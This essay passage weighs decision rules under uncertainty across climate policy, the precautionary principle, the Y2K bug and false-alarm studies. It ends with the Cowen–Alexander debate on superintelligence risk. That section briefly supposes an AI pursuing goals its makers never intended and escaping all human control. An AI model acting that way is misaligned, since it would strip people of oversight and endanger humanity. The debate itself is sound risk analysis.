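| | Cost in a mild world | Cost in a severe world | Highest cost | Greatest regret | Expected cost at a 5% chance of a severe world |
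|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drastic action** | 28 | 28 | **28** | 28 | 28 |
| **Moderate action** | 10 | 30 | 30 | **10** | 11 |
| **Waiting** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 72 | **5** |

Each rule picks the option with the bold figure in its column, so the three rules recommend three different policies.

Calculating an expected cost requires a probability. If p is the chance of a severe world, waiting has an expected cost of 100p and moderate action has one of 10 + 20p. These are equal when p is 12.5%, and above that point moderate action has the lower expected cost. Drastic action has the lowest expected cost only when p is above 90%. As with the dam, people whose estimates all lie between 12.5% and 90% can agree on moderate action without agreeing on a probability.

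Minimising the worst-case cost requires no probabilities. It favours drastic action, which costs at most 28, while moderate action could cost 30 and waiting 100. But drastic action costs only 2 less than moderate action if the world is severe, and 18 more if it is mild. Someone minimising expected cost would choose drastic over moderate action only if they were at least 90% sure of a severe world.

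Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same world. In a mild world, waiting is best, so drastic action has a regret of 28 and moderate action a regret of 10. In a severe world, drastic action is best, so moderate action has a regret of 2 and waiting a regret of 72. Minimising the greatest regret, a rule from a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, therefore favours moderate action, whose greatest regret is 10.

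Oddly, under this rule, adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose engineers offer to shade the planet from the sun. The total cost would be 1 in a severe world but 50 in a mild one, which the shade would cool too much. The lowest possible cost in a severe world is now 1, so the greatest regret from moderate action rises to 29, while the greatest regret from drastic action stays at 28. The government would still reject the shade, which has a greatest regret of 50, but it would now choose drastic action instead of moderate action.

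A government could also treat every possibility as equally likely. With two worlds, each has a probability of 50% and moderate action is cheapest. But if the government divides the mild world into nine varieties, the severe world becomes one of ten possibilities. Its probability falls to 10% and waiting becomes cheapest, even though nothing about the climate has changed.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied some of these rules to 100 climate-economy models, which they built from published assumptions about growth, the climate, abatement costs and damage. They found the best policy for each model and tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret brought carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. About 80% of the policies reached zero later than that. When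 they gave the models equal probabilities and chose the policy with the best average result, emissions reached zero nearly thirty years later than under the smallest-regret policy.

The regret rule favoured fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tons too little. The largest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, so the result probably depends heavily on which models are included. The study assumes that governments never adjust their policies as they learn, which removes the main advantage of waiting.

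Dislike of regret cannot account for all of the thirty-year gap between the two dates. Rennels and colleagues found that minimising the average regret, instead of the greatest, also led to zero emissions in 2050. But minimising average regret should normally give the same answer as minimising average cost. If the two worlds in the table are equally likely, for example, each option's average regret is its average cost minus 14, so the ranking does not change. Some of the gap may arise because Rennels and colleagues chose the regret policies from their 100 candidates but calculated the equal-probability policy separately.

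### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme outcomes

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst outcomes could dominate any calculation of expected cost. No society has lived through 7 or 10°C of warming, so experience cannot show how likely it is or what it would do. Weitzman showed that allowing for this ignorance produces a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which probabilities shrink only slowly as outcomes get worse. He averaged 22 studies cited by the IPCC and estimated about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming.

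His theorem, which became known as the dismal theorem, concerns what people should give up today to be sure of having one more unit of consumption in the future. A unit is worth more to poorer people. Suppose an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves, as it does when γ is 2. The total expected value is finite if each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, because each then adds only 0.4 times as much as the last. If each halving is instead half as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total is infinite. People should then give up almost everything they have to protect a little consumption in the worst possible future.

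Nordhaus replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution was important, but thought the theorem held only under special conditions. It needs both a fat tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as people approach starvation. Societies do not act as if they value consumption this way, since they spend only modest sums on remote dangers such as asteroid impacts. If they did, every remote danger with a fat tail would justify unlimited spending. Nordhaus also found that a catastrophe occurred in his model only if the climate was very sensitive, the damage rose very steeply, and governments failed to respond.

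Weitzman accepted that nobody should take the infinity literally. An analyst can avoid it by setting a limit on how bad things can get, but the result may then depend mostly on that limit. In the example with the fat tail, stopping after twenty halvings gives a total about a thousand times as large as stopping after ten. Weitzman was also less confident that governments could correct their policies in time, because the gas would already be in the air when they discovered the danger.

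The table shows that part of Weitzman's argument holds even without the infinity. If waiting in a severe world cost 1,000 instead of 100, moderate action would beat waiting whenever the probability of a severe world was above about 1%. Disagreement about probabilities can therefore matter less than disagreement about how bad the worst case is. Nordhaus's reply is also persuasive, because a rule that requires unlimited spending on one danger cannot help a government that faces several. Later evidence has made very high warming look less likely. The IPCC's 2021 report implies roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, although it cannot rule out higher figures.

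### The precautionary principle

The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle, rejects a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The climate convention of the same year has a very similar sentence. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to see the Rio wording as a truism, since no reasonable rule would require full certainty before acting. In the table, the Rio wording rules out the argument that we should wait because nobody has proved the world is severe. A government could still justify waiting by putting the chance of a severe world at 5% and saying that moderate action is therefore not cost-effective.

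Politicians sometimes use the argument that Rio excludes. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to a group of senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol and would not make power plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions. He cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and the solutions to it. He also argued that the protocol exempted most of the world and that the cuts would be expensive. The Rio wording allows these last two objections because they concern whether the measures were worthwhile.

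Strong versions of the principle require much more. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that an activity "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand its possible harms. The table shows how Sunstein's objection to such rules applies to climate policy. Waiting could cost 100, but drastic action costs 28 in either world, and expensive energy can harm people's health as well as their incomes. A rule against risking any harm therefore leaves a government with no permissible option.

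Sunstein adds that people notice the dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how improbable they are. They also tend to trust nature more than technology and forget the side effects of regulation. Germany's 2011 decision to close its nuclear plants may be an example. It removed the risk of an accident at those plants but also gave up low-carbon electricity that could have replaced coal.

### Peterson's incoherence argument

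The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent* (2006), trying to prove that the principle, used as a rule for choosing between actions, contradicts other requirements of rational choice. According to Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal ones and assumes that people can judge which are more likely without giving exact probabilities. His version of the principle tells people to prefer the action less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, provided the outcomes are equally bad, the risks are not negligible and the difference in likelihood is large enough.

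Two of Peterson's other requirements are standard. People must be able to rank their options consistently, and they must not prefer an option that is never better than another. He adds an "Archimedean" condition, which allows trade-offs. If a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse one more likely, some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it. Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four requirements. Suppose, for example, that one policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe and another has a 4% chance but makes people much richer. If the extra wealth can exactly offset the added risk, the policies are equally good, but if the principle applies, the safer one must be better.

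Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome. Many supporters of the precautionary principle consider it most useful when people cannot do this, as with the unexpected damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also objects that the Archimedean condition assumes ordinary benefits can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe, which supporters of the principle deny. If they reject that condition, there is no contradiction.

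The third objection is that Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To illustrate with invented numbers, one repair has a 10% chance of killing the team in one way. The other could kill the team in five ways, each with a 5% chance, for a total of 25%. Peterson's version favours the second repair because 5% is less than 10%, but a cautious person would choose the first.

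These objections defeat Peterson's proof, but as Boyer-Kassem acknowledges, they do not show that a coherent version exists. Stefánsson later proved stronger results that apply to supporters who accept some trade-offs. Ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk can produce circular preferences. Suppose a government's rule is to ignore any difference below half a percentage point. It could accept ten increases of 0.3 points, each in exchange for a little more wealth. Together they add 3 points, which the rule would forbid as a single increase. Greenhouse gases create this problem in practice, because each new power station adds very little to the danger.

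Ignoring all risks below a fixed level avoids the circle, but many policies could each carry a risk below that level while their combined risk is well above it. Stefánsson concludes that the government would have to assess every policy it will ever consider at the same time, which is impossible. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, told Stefánsson that he thinks these results show which standard requirements of rational choice he must reject.

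### Three repairs

Stephen Gardiner, Daniel Steel, and Nassim Taleb and colleagues have each tried to limit the principle so that it gives usable advice.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Gardiner recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities and care little about doing better than the outcome they can guarantee. The other options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the dangers must be realistic. These conditions address Sunstein's objection because they keep the rule from applying to every imaginable harm.

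In the table, the government can guarantee a cost of 28 by taking drastic action. Gardiner's rule gives it a good reason to reject waiting if a cost of 100 is unacceptable and nobody can defend a probability. The rule does not clearly justify drastic action over moderate action. If 28 is acceptable, a worst case of 30 should be too, and a poor country would care a great deal about paying 10 instead of 28. If the government had good evidence for a 5% chance of a severe world, Gardiner's conditions would not be met, and his rule would give no reason to reject waiting.

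Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) relies on proportionality. One version of the principle he discusses, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, calls for phasing out or restricting an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could lead from it to a catastrophe. The remedy must pass the same test, so it cannot risk another catastrophe. Among the remedies that pass, Steel favours the one with the lowest cost.

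If a cost of 100 is a catastrophe and costs of 28 and 30 are not, this rule excludes waiting and selects moderate action, the cheaper remedy. But much depends on the threshold for catastrophe. If it is 29, only drastic action passes, and if it is 25, nothing does, which brings back Sunstein's problem. The rule also gives little weight to the probability of the danger. At a 0.1% chance of a severe world, moderate action has an expected cost of about 10, a hundred times that of waiting, yet Steel's rule would still require it if the mechanism were plausible enough. Supporters may accept that cost as insurance, but they should say how much they would accept.

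Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, limit the principle to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. They leave local harms, including those from small amounts of nuclear power, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They point out that repeated small risks of ruin add up. A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no benefit can justify any real chance of it.

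A cost of 100 is finite, so on their view the government in the table should use ordinary methods, and at a 5% chance it should wait. Now suppose a severe world could bring ruin. If waiting carries some chance of ruin and the other two options carry none, under their rule the government must not wait, however small that chance is. But if moderate action leaves a 1% chance of ruin and drastic action leaves a 0.1% chance, all three options have an infinite expected cost, so the calculation cannot rank them. The government could choose the option with the smallest chance of ruin, but it would then have to accept any finite cost to reduce that chance even slightly. Nordhaus had raised much the same objection to the dismal theorem.

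Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about climate models are a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) ask what policy would be right if nobody had a reliable model. Their point is a good answer to anyone who treats a doubtful forecast as evidence of safety, but doubt does not always raise the estimated risk. Suppose the models imply a 5% chance of a severe world, and a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that the models are useless. If the sceptic would put the chance of a severe world at 25% without the models, the overall estimate rises to 15%, and moderate action becomes the choice with the lower expected loss. If the sceptic would put it at 1%, the estimate falls to 3%, and waiting remains the better choice.

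## The year 2000 bug and the record of false alarms

Unlike the worst damage from greenhouse gases, the failures expected from the year 2000 bug had a known date. At midnight on 31 December 1999, computers that stored years as two digits would reach 00, and many would read it as 1900. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

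### Two digits for the year

Programmers began storing years as two digits in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive. They expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). But many of the old programs were still running in the 1990s. In 2000, a program that subtracted 65 from 00 to work out the age of someone born in 1965 would get −65. People also worried about embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment, which were much harder to check.

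Some forecasts were extreme. Furedi's *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* quotes a Wall Street economist who thought the bug could cause a famine in the United States and a preacher who warned of nuclear devastation. The consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of companies worldwide would have a critical software failure. Furedi, a sociologist who considers the affair a panic, picked striking predictions. Many officials were less certain. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* records that in June 1998 the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a world recession.

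Estimates of the cost of preparing for the bug are rough because organisations never agreed on how to count it. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives a Commerce Department figure of about $100 billion for the United States and two estimates for the world, $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Some of this money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, so the true cost of the precaution was lower.

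The committee listed hundreds of failures from the first weeks of 2000. A ground station for American spy satellites broke down, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Dialysis machines failed in an Egyptian hospital, as did taxi meters in Nanjing. Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. The committee could not verify each incident or be sure that the date fault had caused it, but it found no serious disruption anywhere.

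The repairs also did some harm. New software meant to fix the date problem filled the government pages of the Milwaukee telephone directory with errors, and the company had to reprint the pages. Lamonts, a chain of 38 department stores, spent $10 million on new registers and other hardware, then filed for bankruptcy and cited the unexpected cost as one reason.

### Why a quiet January fits two stories

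Little would go wrong on 1 January 2000 if the danger was serious and the repairs were good, or if people had exaggerated the danger. The quiet outcome ruled out a serious danger with inadequate repairs, but it showed little about which of the other two explanations was right.

Places that made few repairs provide a better test. In the table below, someone starts out thinking the danger was as likely to be serious as exaggerated. The chances in the second column are invented, and a quiet January is treated as certain if the danger was exaggerated.

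| What an organisation or country did | Chance of a quiet January if the danger was serious | Belief that the danger was serious, after a quiet January |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired thoroughly | 95% | 49% |
| Repaired little | 10% | 9% |
| Repaired little, but received corrected software from elsewhere | 60% | 38% |

A night with few computer failures in a well-prepared country barely changes this person's mind. The same result in an unprepared country would almost settle the question, unless other people's repairs had protected it.

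The faults people found during repairs show that the problem was real. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had failures caused by the bug. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a test on 29 December 1999. But a fault found in a test shows only that something would have failed, not how long the failure would have lasted or how much harm it would have done. The companies that reported failures had fixed nearly all of them without the public noticing.

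Tests of embedded chips, however, lowered the expected failure rate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of the chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the forecast had fallen to 0.001%, or about 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 or more.

### Quiggin's case that much of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin had published sceptical articles before the date change, so he was not relying on hindsight. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems. He argues that organisations should have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the others only if they failed, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

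The action threshold shows when this policy makes sense. Suppose checking and repairing any system in advance costs $10,000. If an office program fails, the late repair and the disruption cost $20,000, so advance repair is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 50%. If a bank's payment system fails, the loss is $1 million, so the threshold is 1%. If each system has a 20% chance of failure, the bank should repair the payment system now and repair the office program only if it fails.

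This reasoning assumes that someone will be available to fix the office program when it fails. If thousands of programs failed in the same week, each owner might have to wait a month for a programmer. The loss from one failure might then be $100,000, which lowers the threshold to 10% and makes it better to repair the program in advance. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether many programs would have failed at once.

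Quiggin had good reasons to expect year 2000 failures to be spread out over time. Accounting programs use both past and future dates, and many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero critical failures.

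That estimate is reasonable, though a count of zero leaves some doubt. If critical failures happen independently and three are expected in a year, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. The record of 1999 was therefore compatible with perhaps six critical failures in 2000, but not with thousands. It was weaker evidence about embedded chips, which do not follow an organisation's financial year. Gartner expected their failures to peak at the date change. Quiggin thought such devices were unlikely to depend critically on the date, because if they did, a momentary loss of power would reset the date and make them fail immediately. The tests that supported him came only in the last months of 1999, so his claim that the evidence was decisive by the middle of that year is stronger for office software than for chips.

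Quiggin's best evidence comes from those who did little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. In November a semi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did most of the schools and small businesses that had made no repairs. Italy's approach was close to Quiggin's policy. The Senate committee listed some of what went wrong there: computers failed at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999, and about 20 small towns reported problems.

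### The replies

The low level of disruption abroad surprised the committee, which offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and did more work in the last two months of 1999 than observers had realised. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations switched to manual operation over the new year or set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies sent out corrected versions worldwide, so the preparations also protected those who had made none.

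Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers and that less advanced countries should have had more of the old programs that caused the trouble. If people had to check every device individually, other countries' work could not have protected Italy. If that work did protect Italy, Australia could have avoided spending most of its estimated A$12 billion by copying the Italians.

The last argument works for one country but not for all of them, because someone had to write the corrected software first. This suggests judging the first repairs separately from the last ones. Correcting a widely used accounting program once could protect thousands of firms, whereas checking every fax machine in a government office protected almost nobody. The evidence from Italy mostly supports Quiggin on the second kind of spending, but it does not show that banks wasted their money repairing the programs that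 handled their accounts.

Failures also went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Bennett told the Senate many people abroad kept quiet about their problems out of embarrassment. An official international website showed no incidents in 32 countries, although news services had reported many there. The failures that people kept quiet were probably small ones, such as wrong invoices, because a long blackout or the closure of a large bank is hard to hide.

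The committee concluded that the whole American effort was justified because research and testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of doing less look too great. It was right to argue from what people knew at the time. But the committee had spent two years urging organisations to act, and it compared a large effort with inaction rather than with the cheaper policy that Quiggin proposed.

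An official or manager who recommended waiting for failures would get modest credit for saving money and a great deal of blame if a system broke down. It was safe to recommend repairing everything, because a quiet January could be attributed to the repairs. Quiggin thinks fear of lawsuits strengthened this incentive in English-speaking countries, where the response was largest. Congress passed a law to discourage such suits in July 1999, but by then most of the time for repairs had gone.

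Hardly anyone tried to find out afterwards which repairs had been worthwhile. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. An organisation could have found out fairly cheaply by keeping copies of some unrepaired programs, setting their clocks forward and recording what broke and how long it took to fix. Without such a comparison, the people who ran the programme could not prove that it had succeeded or learn how to do it for less.

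### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

The uneventful arrival of 2000 is a single case, so it cannot show how often warnings are exaggerated. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which people ignored early warnings of a danger. The editors had also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner set out to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's next collection.

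They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references and interviewed experts. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of works. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific panels where possible, then on national bodies and journals.

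| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Limiting nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | **4** | Warning labels on saccharin |

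The four false alarms were saccharin, the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

The low count depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. The definition excludes the vaccine scare because no government stopped the vaccinations, although the scare was unfounded and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. It also excludes every case in which scientists still disagree, and it is very difficult to show that something is harmless. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group. Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5%. If regulators had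 acted in all 32 uncertain cases and every one had proved harmless, the share would be 41%.

When the study first appeared in a journal, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called the project an excellent idea but objected that its questionable criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" (Cox 2007, *Regulatory False Positives*). A risk can also be real and still exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high elevations, but the critics they were answering had claimed that it posed little or no threat in general. The year 2000 bug would probably count as a real risk on this approach too, since the fault existed, but that would not answer Quiggin's complaint about the size of the response.

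Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published all 88 verdicts so that others could check them. But even if every verdict is correct, the study measures only how often complaints about needless precaution were justified, because the 88 cases are a collection of such complaints. To find out how often precaution is needless, researchers would have to start from a list of precautions. The agency's collection of ignored warnings has the opposite bias, because its editors chose cases that had ended badly. Neither collection can be used to estimate how common its examples are.

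Even a high rate of false alarms would not show that a policy was bad, since sensible precautions against rare disasters usually turn out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner similarly count the swine flu programme as a false alarm but not as an obvious mistake, given what people knew in 1976.

### A random sample of risks

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) came much closer to solving the problem of selection, though it addressed a different question. Many writers believed that Europe had become more cautious than the United States, and cited well-known examples such as genetically modified food. The study examined whether this was true of risks in general.

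They spent about a year building a list of risks from every risk ranking and study of risk perception they could find. The 252 sources gave them 11,992 entries, which they cut to 2,878 different risks by removing duplicates, entries about other regions and entries that were too vague. They then drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently scored each risk as +1 if Europe regulated it more strictly, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They discussed any differences and gave less weight to scores they were unsure of.

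Averaged over all 100 risks and all years, Europe and the United States did not differ significantly in strictness. Europe was stricter throughout on 11 risks, the United States was stricter throughout on 9, and the two were equally strict throughout on 33. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The remaining 12 followed more complicated patterns. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average moved towards greater European strictness by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. A complete reversal on three to six of the risks would have the same effect.

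An essay in The Regulatory Review still argues that a significant shift towards European strictness began around 1990, citing examples such as chemical safety and car emissions. Both accounts could be right. Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk the same weight, so their average would hardly change if Europe had become much stricter on a few very important ones. They also recorded which side was stricter but not by how much, and compared the written rules without checking how well officials enforced them.

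Their method probably also understates the differences. When they could not find information, they scored the two sides as equal, and for 12 of the 100 risks they found no regulations. They sampled at random, but from a list compiled mostly from academic studies in English, and far more of the original entries concerned the United States than Europe. A later book by the same group reached a similar conclusion, drawing on detailed case studies. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise it as finding that both sides apply precaution occasionally and selectively.

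The study does not show whether any of the precautions were needed, because it compared two sets of rules with each other and not with the harm they were meant to prevent. But the same kind of sampling could answer the question that Hansen and Tickner asked. If researchers drew 100 warnings at random from a long list and 10 of the dangers proved real, the share in the whole list would probably be between 5% and 18%. This estimate would be rough, but far better than one based on any number of memorable examples.

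### What a record of warnings would need

Researchers would have to decide which warnings to count before they knew how the warnings had turned out. Each warning they counted would need a date, a source and a definite claim about what harm to expect and by when. For example, "Computers will cause chaos" is too vague to check, but "Thirty per cent of companies will have a critical software failure" is specific enough, provided someone defines "critical".

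The record would also have to include warnings that people heeded and warnings that they ignored. Suppose it contains 1,000 warnings, with these invented results:

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **500 warnings that people heeded** | 10 | 490 |
| **500 warnings that people ignored** | 50 | 450 |

Ignoring a warning was harmless nine times out of ten. But someone who studies only disasters will find that 50 of the 60 followed an ignored warning, and may conclude that ignoring warnings usually leads to disaster. If the heeded warnings were as well founded as the ignored ones, about 50 of them would have ended in harm without any action, so acting prevented about 40 disasters. These successes are among the 490 heeded warnings that ended quietly, but nobody can tell which ones they are, and someone who studies only heeded warnings may call all 490 false alarms.

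The estimate of 40 assumes that the two groups are alike, but they seldom are, because people tend to heed the warnings that look most serious. If a fifth of the heeded warnings would otherwise have ended in harm, action prevented 90 disasters instead of 40. The United States repaired more computers than Italy partly because it depended on them more, so comparing the two countries may understate how useful the repairs were.

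Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing organisations that differed only in their preparations, such as two schools with the same computers where only one school had repaired them. For software, testing unrepaired copies is even better because it shows directly what would have failed. Neither method is available for a pandemic or climate change, so researchers must rely on models of what would have happened, and people who distrusted the warning may distrust the model too.

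### Disagreement about the reference class

Even a perfect record of past warnings would not settle which ones to compare with a new warning. Quiggin compared the year 2000 with other dates that were awkward for computers. Leap years had caused minor errors for decades, and two dates in 1999 that had worried experts passed without incident. By that comparison, the bug looked like a nuisance. Someone who thought the bug might disable many connected systems at once could reply that a leap year had never done that, and compare the bug with large power failures instead. Others might have compared it with predictions that the world was about to end, all of which have been wrong.

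Each comparison is true of the bug in some respect, but choosing between them requires a view about how the failures would have happened, which was what people disputed. Hammitt and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they had to decide what counts as a risk. For example, they removed from their list the possibility that a friend might not appreciate a gift.

A narrow class contains cases that closely resemble the new one, but usually too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Suppose 1% of a country's 5,000 dams have failed, but two of the 40 with the same design and age as the town's dam have failed, which is 5%. If the threshold for lowering the reservoir is 2.5%, the town would wait if it used the rate for all dams and act if it used the rate for similar ones. Two failures in 40 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%, so a councillor can reasonably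 give more weight to the larger record. Another can reasonably reply that most of those 5,000 dams have little in common with the town's.

Fixing the class in advance stops people from choosing whichever one gives the answer they want, but the chosen class may still be wrong. A class can also go out of date. If a danger is growing, warnings that came too early are weak evidence against later ones. The council can at least work out the failure rate for every class that someone is prepared to defend. The choice of class matters only if these rates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do here, so the most useful next step is to find out why the two similar dams failed and whether the town's dam has the same weakness.

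## Arguments about the danger of advanced AI

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it, which could end in human extinction. Many of the same people also expect superintelligence to cure most major diseases. Nobody has built it yet, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, and people disagree about which past events resemble it. Both sides of the debate over this danger have often argued from a single famous example or from the other side's lack of proof.

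### Cowen's case for going ahead

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that most living Americans have known only a period without radical technological change. In his view, AI is ending that period, and nobody can foresee what comes next, just as nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels. He argued that the printing press enabled the scientific revolution and perhaps also the religious wars of the seventeenth century, yet anyone replaying history would keep it.

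Cowen concluded that the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. "All the possibilities are distant," he wrote. He also suspected that thinking about the subject for long enough biases people toward pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe and a working future society is hard to picture. He still supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and had funded some of it.

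He then considered the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. Cowen replied that staying on the ground is not an option. He argued that the calm period was ending anyway, so the choice was whether to face upheaval with or without the benefits of AI. He added that AI might help against other threats to humanity, and that if America waited, China might get there first. He saw no prospect of international cooperation. "We should take the plunge," he wrote. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), which he posted two months later, summarises a further argument about the burden of proof. Cowen thinks the worriers need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

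Cowen's answer about the plane is good because it treats inaction as an option with its own dangers, but comparing those dangers requires numbers. Suppose there is a 6% chance of some other global catastrophe this century, and AI would halve it. Going ahead is then safer only if the chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe is below about 3%, and someone who is agnostic about every scenario cannot say whether it is. Cowen was also less agnostic than he claimed, since he predicted that the good effects of AI would considerably outweigh the bad. His historical examples also suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody would be alive to look back on an invention that had killed everyone.

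### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes the argument that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that wouldn't reassure anyone. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he expected humanity to survive, but he thought the argument would be bad even if AI turned out wonderfully.

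Alexander looked for a stronger argument in Cowen's text and considered three possibilities. The first was that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the estimate should start low. He answered that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%, but that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100%. The second rate is less certain than it sounds, because fossils seldom show why a species disappeared. The second possibility was that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that method, anyone could lower the estimated risk from an approaching alien starship by inventing more stories about it, such as that the aliens' religion requires them to hand out gingerbread cookies. The third was the argument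 from ignorance. Alexander recalled that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors had said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

This is not entirely fair to Cowen, who expected great disruption and never wrote that everything would be fine. His conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the calm was ending anyway, which none of the three arguments includes. But Alexander was right to press him on the word "distant". It could mean 33%, or the 5 to 10% that a survey suggested was typical among AI researchers, or 1%. Some of those figures could easily be high enough to justify slowing down while others are too low.

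Alexander also claims that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure requires a specific argument. This seems reasonable for one yes-or-no question, since ignorance gives no reason to prefer either answer. But the rule fails when we also apply it to "bloxors are both greeblic and frimmish", which we know equally little about. If both statements get 50%, we have to be certain that bloxors are frimmish if they are greeblic, even though we know nothing about either property.

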